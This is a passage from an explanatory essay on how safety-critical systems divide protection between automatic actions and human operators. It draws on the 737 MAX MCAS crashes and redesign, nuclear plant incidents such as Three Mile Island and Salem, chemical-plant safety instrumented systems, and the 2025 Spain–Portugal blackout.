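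The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could resolve it. This was weak evidence, since it came from a single crew that had needed nearly four minutes. On 7 November the agency issued an emergency order requiring crews to turn off the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and his airspeed reading became too low. He engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute.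 MCAS activated four seconds later. The table gives stabiliser positions in units of the aircraft's trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down.

| Time since MCAS first activated | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS moves the stabiliser for 9 seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 s | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims against it from 28 s |
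| 38 s | The crew turns off the stabiliser motor, with the stabiliser at 2.3 |
| 1 min 54 s | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 3 min 11 s | Brief electric trim inputs show that the motor is back on |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS activates again and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3 min 44 s | The recordings end |

The crew used the cut-out switches after 38 seconds, far sooner than the crew on the first Lion Air flight. The switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to move it back. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up.

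Meanwhile the engines stayed close to take-off power, and the speed passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. Boeing's revised checklists note that the hand wheel is easier to turn at lower speeds, so the high speed is a likely reason the first officer could not trim by hand. About four minutes after the sensor failed, the captain looked into an alert and named the left angle-of-attack vane. Less than 20 seconds later, the crew turned the stabiliser motor back on, probably to regain electric trim. They made only two short trim inputs. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

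Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the crash. The Ethiopian bureau concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by the false sensor reading. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB commented that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's BEA also thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

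These views are compatible. Reducing thrust and trimming fully before using the cut-out switches would probably have made the aircraft much easier to control. But the hazard rating depended on ordinary crews responding correctly under pressure. Three crews encountered the fault, and only one landed. The NTSB found that none of the three responded as Boeing had assumed.

### Checks at runtime

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second accident. In November 2020, the FAA approved a redesign in which MCAS still acts automatically at the original threshold, but with added checks on the runtime conditions.

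The first check compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for slight differences between healthy sensors, which arise partly because air flows differently past the two sides of the nose. The faults on the accident flights produced differences of about 20 and 59 degrees, so this check would have caught both.

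Comparing two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, and it misses a fault that affects both in the same way. Some industrial plants use voting among three or more sensors to keep a protective function running when one fails. MCAS can switch off instead, because pilots don't need it in normal flight. If the computers detect an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps running on the other alone. The FAA accepts this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one activation.

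A second change provides that protection by limiting MCAS to one activation for each episode of high angle of attack. The pilots' trim switches no longer reset MCAS. It can activate again only after the measured angle falls well below the threshold, so a sensor stuck on a high reading cannot keep triggering it.

The third change limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total. The software compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference becomes too large, MCAS switches off while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* remarks on how little had to change to make a wrongly triggered MCAS harmless.

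The FAA also no longer allows safe flight to depend on how quickly the crew completes an emergency checklist after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. A wider review found a very unlikely computer fault that still required a prompt response from the crew, so each of the two flight control computers now checks the other's stabiliser commands and can block them if they differ from its own calculation for a total of one second.

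Boeing's *737 Updates* describes the same comparison, single activation and limited movement, and says that pilots can override MCAS at any time. The override was the main protection against a false reading in the original design, but it now supplements these automatic limits.

### Would a prompt have prevented the accidents?

If MCAS had displayed "Angle of attack high. Trim nose down?" and waited for confirmation, the prompt would probably have prevented both accidents, but mainly because a busy crew would not have answered it. When MCAS first activated on flight 302, the captain was reporting a flight control problem, the first officer was about to call air traffic control, and a ground warning was sounding. An unanswered prompt would have left the stabiliser where it was, and there was no need to move it.

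If the captain had answered, he might well have approved the proposal. His stick shaker was warning of a stall and his display showed a dangerously low speed. Both seemed to support the proposal, but they relied on the same faulty sensor. The first officer's instruments were correct, but the pilots would have had to compare the two sides and work out which to trust. Airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator study often accepted wrong proposals, especially when short of time.

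Repeated prompts would have given the crew more chances to approve one wrongly. If a crew approved one in 20 wrong prompts, and each answer were independent, it would have a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20. A single approval might not have been fatal, since the crew of flight 610 trimmed against more than 20 activations before losing control. The danger would have come from several approvals close together, or from one that the crew did not correct.

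A veto would have helped much less, because the stabiliser would still have pushed the nose down if the crew were too busy to object. Announcing each movement might still have helped the pilots identify its cause.

Requiring pilot confirmation would also have stopped MCAS from doing its job, which is to make the control column feel heavier while the pilot is pulling into a tight turn or towards a stall. The FAA requires the correct feel throughout such a manoeuvre, but the column would not feel right until the pilot had read and answered a prompt. If pilots left most prompts unanswered, the effect would be much the same as removing MCAS, which the FAA does not allow without a comparable replacement.

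Comparing the sensors would have protected both flights without requiring the pilots to confirm anything. The crews would still have had to deal with a stick shaker and false speed readings, but MCAS would not have been moving the stabiliser against their inputs.

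## Nuclear and chemical plants: automatic shutdown or operator action

Boeing's redesigned MCAS can switch itself off when its sensors disagree, but the protective equipment on a nuclear reactor rarely can. If a reactor loses its cooling water and nothing responds, the fuel can melt even after the chain reaction has stopped. Designers of reactors and chemical plants automate the fastest protective actions and leave slower ones to operators, and they have to justify this division with figures for timing and failure rates.

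### The first thirty minutes

In Britain, the dividing line between automatic and operator action is about half an hour. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. Under the guide, safety systems should respond to these faults automatically, and the plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without human help.

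The rule limits what a plant's safety case may rely on, but operators can still act during that half-hour. They may start a safety system before its automatic trigger does, or try to restore one that has failed. However, they should not be able to turn off or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet know what has happened. The rule also makes designers build equipment with enough capacity, such as a cooling tank that will not run dry while the crew works out the problem.

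Later operator actions have to pass a stricter version of the time-budget test. Suppose emergency cooling must start within 45 minutes of the first alarm. In simulator exercises, a crew is ready to act after 12 minutes and needs 6 more to start the cooling. The crew would finish at minute 18, but in the safety case its work can't start before minute 30, so it finishes at minute 36, with nine minutes to spare. If cooling had to start within 25 minutes, a new plant would normally need an automatic start, however fast its crews were. For older plants, ONR considers exceptions case by case.

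Other bodies use similar figures. The association of Western European nuclear regulators counts the 30 minutes from the fault, while ONR counts them from when the control room receives an indication of it. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant, where someone has to walk to the equipment.

Half an hour is too long for some jobs. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already watching the load and can deal with any fault by stopping the crane. The driver has almost nothing to diagnose, so the safety case may allow much less time for a response.

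### Shorter times for commoner faults

The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8 sets minimum times for operator actions that vary with the kind of event. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, provided a way to decide whether an operator could take a particular action or an automatic system had to. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the 1994 edition's minimum times, which came from measurements of crews in simulators. In the table, n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch.

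| Expected frequency of the event at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total, one manipulation | Total, four manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 | 10 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 | 17 |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 | 29 |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean reactor design company, think a flat 30-minute delay is often too pessimistic. Their example is a break in a pipe that drains water from the reactor's cooling circuit. Korean plants assumed that operators would stop the leak after 30 minutes, while the US regulator accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants were based. Assuming a longer leak makes the calculated consequences worse, even though the plant and its crew are the same. The company has an interest in looser assumptions, but the objection is reasonable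 for a common fault with a simple remedy.

The standard also limits operators to safety actions in which one wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design limits. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and keep track of their time limits. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024, according to ANS's *LLWRCC Org Chart*.

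### Showing that a crew is fast enough

A plant can estimate how long its crew needs for a task by breaking the task into steps, timing crews in a simulator, or watching them walk through it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found in the 1990s that some companies had replaced automatic actions with manual ones without properly estimating the time needed. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes two cases.

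The first was at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. After a pipe break, emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank, and the crew has to switch the pumps to another supply before the tank empties. The switch took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company changed the procedure, leaving 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small break. In the hardest case, a valve failed to close automatically. The simulator could not reproduce that failure, so nobody had tested whether a crew could do the extra work in time.

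At the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota, tests in 1995 showed that an emergency pipe might not bring in enough river water after an earthquake. The company planned for operators to shut off less important uses of the water. It assumed they would have at least an hour because a canal would keep supplying water, although the canal was not built to withstand an earthquake. The NRC fined the company. The operators might well have been quick enough, but the plan relied on a doubtful assumption about how much time they would have.

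The NRC's *Item B-17* includes a 1982 estimate of the costs and benefits of automating more of the operators' actions. It assumed that automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These were working assumptions, and the estimate was uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100. Further automation would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, because operators by then had better training, simulators and emergency procedures.

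### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the automatic cooling worked, but the operators reduced it. The reactor, like many others, had two water circuits. Water in the first, kept at high pressure, carried heat from the core to the second, where the heat made steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, normally part water and part steam, controlled the pressure in the first circuit.

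Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the second circuit stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the first circuit rose, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened. Eight seconds into the accident, the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the electric power to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed.

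Two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered two large emergency pumps, which began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressuriser, so the level there was high and rising. The operators thought this meant the system had too much water. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed the water level around the core. The reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so designers had seen no need for one.

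Other readings pointed to a leak. Pressure in the first circuit was falling, water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. But more than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and the pipe often ran hot because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident. The operators did not close a backup valve until 2 hours and 22 minutes into the accident. By then, part of the core was out of the water and badly damaged. The core partly melted, but the small release of radioactive material had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

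More than 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The emergency pumps could deliver about three times that, so the core would probably have stayed covered if the operators had left them running.

Requiring confirmation before the pumps started would not have helped. The crew turned the pumps down because of the pressuriser level and might have refused to start them for the same reason. A rule like ONR's would have been more useful, because the operators reduced the cooling less than five minutes into the accident, while pressure was still low.

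Under such a rule, operators also cannot stop pumps triggered by a faulty sensor, and have to deal with the unwanted water for as long as the false signal lasts. The two 737 MAX crews that crashed needed a way to stop an automatic action for good, which this rule takes away. Too much cooling water is usually less dangerous than too little, but repeated nose-down commands can destroy an aircraft. A designer should block operators from stopping an action only when a false activation is clearly less harmful than stopping the action when it is needed.

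Before the accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer. An engineer at the company had warned 13 months earlier that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning had no effect. After the accident, the NRC required better operator training, control room instruments and automatic shutdown equipment.

### Salem

Four years later, the automatic shutdown at Salem Unit 1 failed twice in four days, and operators shut the reactor down by hand.

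Opening either of two circuit breakers would shut down the reactor by letting the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage device and a shunt trip. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device. A manual command went to both devices, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

On 25 February 1983, the reactor was starting up and at 12% power when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down manually 25 seconds later (Frahm, 1983, *Licensee Event Report*), which worked because the manual command reached the shunt trip. The NRC bulletin puts the delay at about 30 seconds.

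The operators had acted on their own reading of the plant and realised only about 30 minutes later that the automatic shutdown had failed, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983). When staff re-examined a computer printout the next day, they found that the automatic shutdown had also failed on 22 February. The breakers had failed that day about three seconds before the operators shut the reactor down manually, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The operators' quick response had hidden the fault, and the reactor went back into service with it.

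The NRC blamed wear, made worse by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. The manufacturer had recommended regular cleaning and lubrication in 1974, after a similar breaker failed at another plant. But Salem had done no preventive maintenance on its breakers since installing them, and its equipment list did not include them.

On both occasions, the operators took 20 to 30 seconds to decide on a manual shutdown. They did not routinely act on the alarm panel alone, because neighbouring panels had been unreliable, so they confirmed each alarm against other instruments. The NRC had the company change the procedure to require operators to shut the reactor down as soon as the panels showed a valid demand, without first assessing the rest of the plant.

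The crew probably had enough time for its checks. In the worst case that NRC staff considered, stopping the turbine within about 90 seconds of losing feedwater would keep the pressure within design limits, even if the reactor kept running. A walk-through of the control room showed that an operator could take all the necessary actions in less than 30 seconds. But the steps were not easy to remember under pressure. After the company retrained its operators, only one of the five test papers the NRC reviewed listed the seven steps for a manual shutdown correctly.

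Salem is good evidence for keeping a manual backup, but the backup worked partly because the manual command took a different route from the automatic signal. If the manual command had reached only the undervoltage devices, pressing the switch would probably have done nothing. NRC's *Issue 75* records that the agency later required plants with similar reactors to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip too.

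### Protection in a chemical plant

Refineries and chemical plants also separate protection from everyday control. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. A safety instrumented system detects dangerous values and acts when the ordinary controls have failed. The international standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for designing, testing and maintaining such systems.

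A protective function has a sensor, a logic unit and a device that acts on the process, usually a valve. If the sensor detects too much pressure in a vessel, the logic unit closes the valve that feeds it. All three parts have to work, so the function fails if the valve sticks, even if the sensor is working perfectly.

The standard rates each function by its chance of failing when needed. At safety integrity level 1, that chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 2 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

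Suppose the pressure in a vessel reaches a dangerous level once in ten years. If the protection fails on one demand in ten, the expected rate of accidents is

0.1 demands a year × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one per century

With a failure chance of 0.01, the accident rate falls to 0.001 a year, or one per thousand years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of at least one accident, compared with about 26% at one per century.

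These figures depend on testing, because a sensor can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a sensor fails in a dangerous way on average once in 50 years. If the plant tests it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the sensor is not working about 1% of the time. If the plant tests it every five years, that rises to about 5%. The ratings assume that the plant keeps to its testing schedule.

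### How much an alarm counts

An operator who responds to an alarm can count as another layer of protection. Many chemical plants use layer of protection analysis for these calculations, and they usually assume that the operator fails at least one time in ten. To justify even that assumption, a plant should show that the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do, and there is enough time to do it. The NRC assumed a failure rate ten times lower for stressed reactor operators, but neither figure measures a particular crew's performance.

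If the alarm fails one time in ten, the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, and the two fail independently, both should fail together once in 1,000 demands. With one demand every ten years, that means one accident in 10,000 years. Now suppose they share a pressure sensor that is broken 0.5% of the time, and that the failure chances already include this. When the sensor is broken, neither the alarm nor the shutdown works, so the expected accident rate is about one in 1,800 years, more than five times as high.

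A refinery fire near Toledo, Ohio, shows how alarms can fail even when they sound. On 20 September 2022, an upset at the BP-Husky refinery sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a drum that normally held fuel gas. Two brothers working there opened valves to drain the drum, which released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both.

In its 2024 report, the US Chemical Safety Board found that more than 3,700 alarms had sounded in the 12 hours before the fire, or about one every 12 seconds. The alarm industry usually defines an "alarm flood" as ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and the refinery averaged about five times that rate over those 12 hours. The board concluded that the flood had distracted and overwhelmed the staff, causing delays and mistakes in their response to important alarms. It recommended engineered controls to prevent liquid overflow that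 did not rely solely on people.

A one-in-ten failure rate for operator response is based on an operator who can pay attention to the alarm. A serious upset can set off hundreds of alarms, and the same few people must respond to all of them, even though the plant's calculations may have counted each alarm as a separate layer of protection. The estimate is therefore least reliable during a large upset, when the plant most needs that protection.

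### False trips and bypasses

Automatic protection causes problems when it shuts down a healthy plant. Such a false trip stops production and may damage equipment or spoil the material inside it. A 1,000-megawatt power station that stays off for one day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. Restarting also takes the plant through conditions that are less stable and less familiar to operators than normal running.

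Frequent operation can wear out protective equipment. The NRC's list of possible contributors to the breaker failures at Salem included more frequent use than the designers had intended. The NRC also rejected the company's proposal to test the shunt trips every week, out of the same concern about wear.

False trips can also lead operators to bypass the protection. If a vessel needs a shutdown once in ten years and its protection causes a false one every year, ten out of 11 shutdowns are false. An operator who has seen several false shutdowns may conclude that the sensor is faulty and bypass it, so that its signal can no longer cause a shutdown.

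Staff sometimes have legitimate reasons to bypass protection, such as testing a sensor on a running plant or starting a pump whose low-flow protection would otherwise stop it before the flow built up. IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep operating with protection bypassed only if other measures adequately reduce the risk in the meantime. The danger is that staff leave a temporary bypass in place because removing it might bring back the false trips.

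Even short bypasses can make reliable equipment much less reliable. Take the protection that fails on one demand in a hundred, and suppose staff bypass it for 5% of the year, about 18 days. Its overall chance of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.0595, and the expected accident rate goes from one in 1,000 years to one in about 170. This assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. If operators bypass the protection because the process is unstable, the true rate will be higher.

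### Voting among sensors

Plants can reduce false trips without giving up much protection by using several sensors. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut the plant down, while a two-out-of-three arrangement requires signals from at least two.

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed unnoticed when a real demand arises. A one-out-of-two arrangement fails only if both sensors have failed, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. A two-out-of-three arrangement fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about three times as high, or 0.0003.

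The third sensor reduces false trips. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and staff repair it within three days. If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, a false trip would happen about once in five years. If two of three sensors must agree, a false trip requires a second false signal before the first sensor is repaired, which would happen about once in 2,000 years. Staff can also take one sensor out for testing while the other two continue to protect the plant.

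These results assume that the sensors fail independently, but one technician may miscalibrate them all, or one cold night may freeze all their pipes. The table shows the results if one failure in ten, dangerous or false, affects every sensor at once.

| | One sensor | One out of two | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a missed action, independent failures | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
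| Chance of a missed action, 10% shared | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Years between false trips, independent failures | 10 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Years between false trips, 10% shared | 10 | 5 | 96 |

With shared failures, a second sensor makes a missed action only about nine times less likely, instead of the 100 times expected if the sensors failed independently. Adding more identical sensors would barely help, because shared failures alone contribute 0.001 to the probability of a missed action. A sensor of a different type, or one maintained on a different schedule by a different technician, could help more.

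Salem's two breakers were in a one-out-of-two arrangement, meaning that either could shut the reactor down. If each had failed independently on one demand in 100, both would have failed together once in 10,000 demands. But they shared the same design and poor maintenance, and they failed together twice within four days. Single breakers had already failed at Salem and at four other plants, but each time the other breaker opened and shut the reactor down. Those earlier failures were a warning that the breakers in a pair might not fail independently.

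### Reactors that need little from their operators

Newer reactors can go well beyond half an hour without human action. The Westinghouse AP1000, two of which began commercial operation in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, has safety systems that can cool the reactor for 72 hours without an operator. They use gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure instead of powered pumps.

In May 2025, the NRC approved a 77-megawatt version of NuScale's small reactor, whose modules sit in a large pool of water. If the power fails, valves open without a command and natural circulation carries the heat into the pool. NuScale's safety analysis does not rely on operator action during design-basis accidents, which the plant must be designed to withstand.

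In 2023, Chinese researchers tested another design by cutting off the cooling to two reactor modules at Shidao Bay, each producing 200 megawatts of heat. The modules, which use fuel that tolerates very high temperatures, cooled down naturally without emergency cooling. This is stronger evidence than a calculation, but it covers one type of accident in one design, and the modules were smaller than conventional reactors.

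A plant that doesn't need operators to act quickly in an accident may still be vulnerable to mistakes they make later. In 2020, during the review of an earlier NuScale design of this kind, the NRC's advisory committee raised a problem with boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to help suppress the chain reaction. Steam leaves the boron behind, so the water that condenses from it contains little. The committee was concerned that operators trying to recover from an accident might push this water into the core and restart the reaction.

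In October 2024, the NRC proposed a new class of operator, who would not need an individual NRC licence, for plants that can deal with accidents without human action. For other plants, the older time limits still apply, and ONR does not plan to review its 30-minute guidance again until November 2029.

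## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, the operators of Spain's power grid had about one minute between the start of a rapid rise in voltage and the first large loss of generation. British nuclear plants, by comparison, have to cope with a fast fault for about half an hour without their operators' help. The Spanish operators manually switched the equipment that could have lowered the voltage, and they could not connect enough of it in time. Meanwhile, automatic protection was disconnecting power plants, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Soon after 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power.

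More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected countries. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single cause. It called the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind to involve excessive voltage.

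### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

Voltage drives current through a wire, roughly as pressure drives water through a pipe. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Too high a voltage can damage equipment, and too low a voltage can stop it from working properly.

The grid uses alternating current, which changes direction many times a second. Some equipment stores energy for part of each cycle and then returns it. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power. It does no useful work, but it affects the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that capacitors "produce" reactive power, which raises the voltage, while coils "consume" it, which lowers the voltage. Sending reactive power over long distances causes large voltage differences, so operators have to control voltage locally.

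A power line behaves like a capacitor and a coil at once:

net reactive power produced = ωCV² − ωLI²

Here V is the voltage, I is the current, C and L are the line's capacitance and inductance, and ω depends on the grid's frequency. The first term stays almost constant because the voltage changes little, while the second grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore tends to lower the voltage, and a lightly loaded one tends to raise it. For example, a line that produces 60 units of reactive power and consumes 100 at full current takes a net 40 units from the grid. At half the current it consumes only 25, so it adds a net 35.

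Operators can remove surplus reactive power with a shunt reactor, which is a large coil. An ordinary shunt reactor is either on or off. The generators in nuclear, gas, coal and hydroelectric plants can adjust their reactive power smoothly as the voltage changes. Engineers call this dynamic voltage control.

Solar and wind plants can do this too, through the electronic inverters that connect them to the grid. But Spain's rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. The plants near Granada that disconnected first were producing 355 megawatts (MW) and absorbing 165 megavars (Mvar), the unit of reactive power. At that ratio, if their output had been cut by a fifth, they would have absorbed 33 Mvar less, even with the voltage already too high.

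### The oscillations after noon

Monday 28 April was mild and sunny, with low demand. At 12:30, renewables supplied 82% of Spain's generation, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee*. Eleven thermal plants with a duty to control voltage were running, fewer than on any earlier day that year. Another, in the south-west, had broken down the evening before. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, had scheduled a replacement only for a few hours up to 9 a.m., because it expected adequate voltage control after that.

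At 12:03 the voltage and frequency began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds, and continued for almost five minutes. At one substation in Extremadura, the voltage varied by more than 32 kV between peak and trough. The government committee found that the output of a solar plant in Badajoz was oscillating in a similar pattern, unlike that of neighbouring plants. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which the Iberian grid swung against the central European grid about once every five seconds for more than three minutes.

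Oscillations can grow until parts of a grid separate, so Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart followed a procedure they had agreed on in advance. They reduced Spain's exports and set a direct-current link to send a constant 1,000 MW to France. Red Eléctrica also reconnected lines that it had left open because demand was low. These steps reduced the oscillations, but they spread less power over more lines, and lightly loaded lines raise voltage.

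During the oscillations, the voltage dropped below 390 kV in places. In response, operators disconnected shunt reactors, including eight between 12:04 and 12:24. The voltage climbed after 12:22, and operators connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. The names in the Government of Spain's log show that only three of those five were among the eight disconnected earlier. The other five of the eight appear to have still been off when the voltage began its final rise.

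Red Eléctrica also looked for another thermal plant to start in the south. The quickest available one needed an hour and a half, so the operator scheduled it for 14:00.

By 12:30 the oscillations had stopped. The voltage on the main network was between 410 and 420 kV, within Spain's limits, and falling. Nobody looking only at those readings had an obvious reason to connect more reactors.

### The collapse

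From 12:32:00 the voltage rose almost steadily across the Spanish network. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar generators shut down or cut their output, which removed another 208 MW. Demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems had switched off and their owners were drawing power from the grid instead. Red Eléctrica had requested a reduction in exports to Portugal to calm the oscillations, and thought this reduction explained some of the change.

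| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz province disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | Load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
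| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:30 | The Spanish mainland is without voltage |

The three main losses add up to 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spanish demand and roughly twice the output of the largest single generator whose loss Spain plans for. The main problem was rising voltage rather than the shortage of generation. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines around it carried less current. Both effects raised the voltage, which made other plants disconnect.

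### Too fast for manual switching

At 12:32, operators had only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time.

Readings from the Olmedilla substation show roughly how long operators had to respond. The voltage there rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. At a steady rate, it would have passed 420 kV, the normal European upper limit, after about 27 seconds. An alarm set at that level would have given operators about 30 seconds to notice it, decide which reactors to use, and connect them before the Granada transformer tripped. A few minutes earlier, they had connected the first reactor about four minutes after the voltage began to climb. That was much slower than they now needed to be, but the voltage was still within limits then, so it doesn't show how fast they could have responded.

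According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required from generators and the amount those generators supplied. Operators could see that voltage was high, but not that some of the plants they relied on were doing too little to lower it.

A prompt such as "Connect this reactor?" would have saved some time on diagnosis, but someone would still have had to answer several prompts within half a minute. Confirmation would also usually prevent little harm, because an unnecessary reactor lowers the voltage nearby and an operator can disconnect it again. W in the earlier inequality is therefore small in normal conditions, but it would be larger during an oscillation that had already lowered the voltage to 375 kV.

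The 58% figure covers the whole country, so it doesn't show how much unused capacity was in the right places. Reactors in the north would have done little for Granada or Badajoz. Still, the panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Bialek notes that about half the reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

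### Protection that disconnected plants too early

Power plants have automatic overvoltage protection that disconnects them when high voltage could damage their equipment. Spanish rules require plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, and to withstand some higher voltages for a limited time. But Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, so there was little or no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The normal limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV, which leaves a larger margin.

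Some plants didn't even provide the margin the rules required. The panel found protection set to trip below the required voltage, or to trip instantly when it should have allowed a short spike to pass.

The loss near Granada shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether a trip was justified. The transformer there connected the 400 kV grid to a 220 kV network shared by several plants. Its protection acted without delay when the voltage on the 220 kV side passed 242.5 kV, about 10% above nominal. Just before the trip, Red Eléctrica had measured 418 kV on the grid side, which at the transformer's nominal ratio corresponds to only about 230 kV on the other side, below the trip threshold.

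The owner said that the protection had measured about 243 kV and worked correctly. Both measurements could be right if the transformer was not at its nominal ratio. The tap changer on such a transformer adjusts the ratio slowly, in mechanical steps. If it was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, the voltage on the 220 kV side would have been too high when the grid voltage rose. But the owner could not say what the tap changer's setting was, and other recordings from the site showed no voltage more than 8% above nominal. The government committee concluded that the data could fit an early disconnection, which would be a false trip.

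The causes of the later losses are also unclear. In Seville province, 550 MW disconnected when Red Eléctrica's reading was just under 438 kV. The owner said the protection had detected an overvoltage, but its recording contained a distortion, and the committee could not establish whether the distortion had caused the trip. Bialek reports that the panel could not find the cause of most trips in the 928 MW group. He also says transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, although the committee cites a reading of 443 kV at a plant in Badajoz half a second earlier. Probably some plants disconnected too early and others were entitled to disconnect when they did.

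After 12:33:18, even correctly set protection would have disconnected many plants, because the voltage had passed the level they were required to withstand.

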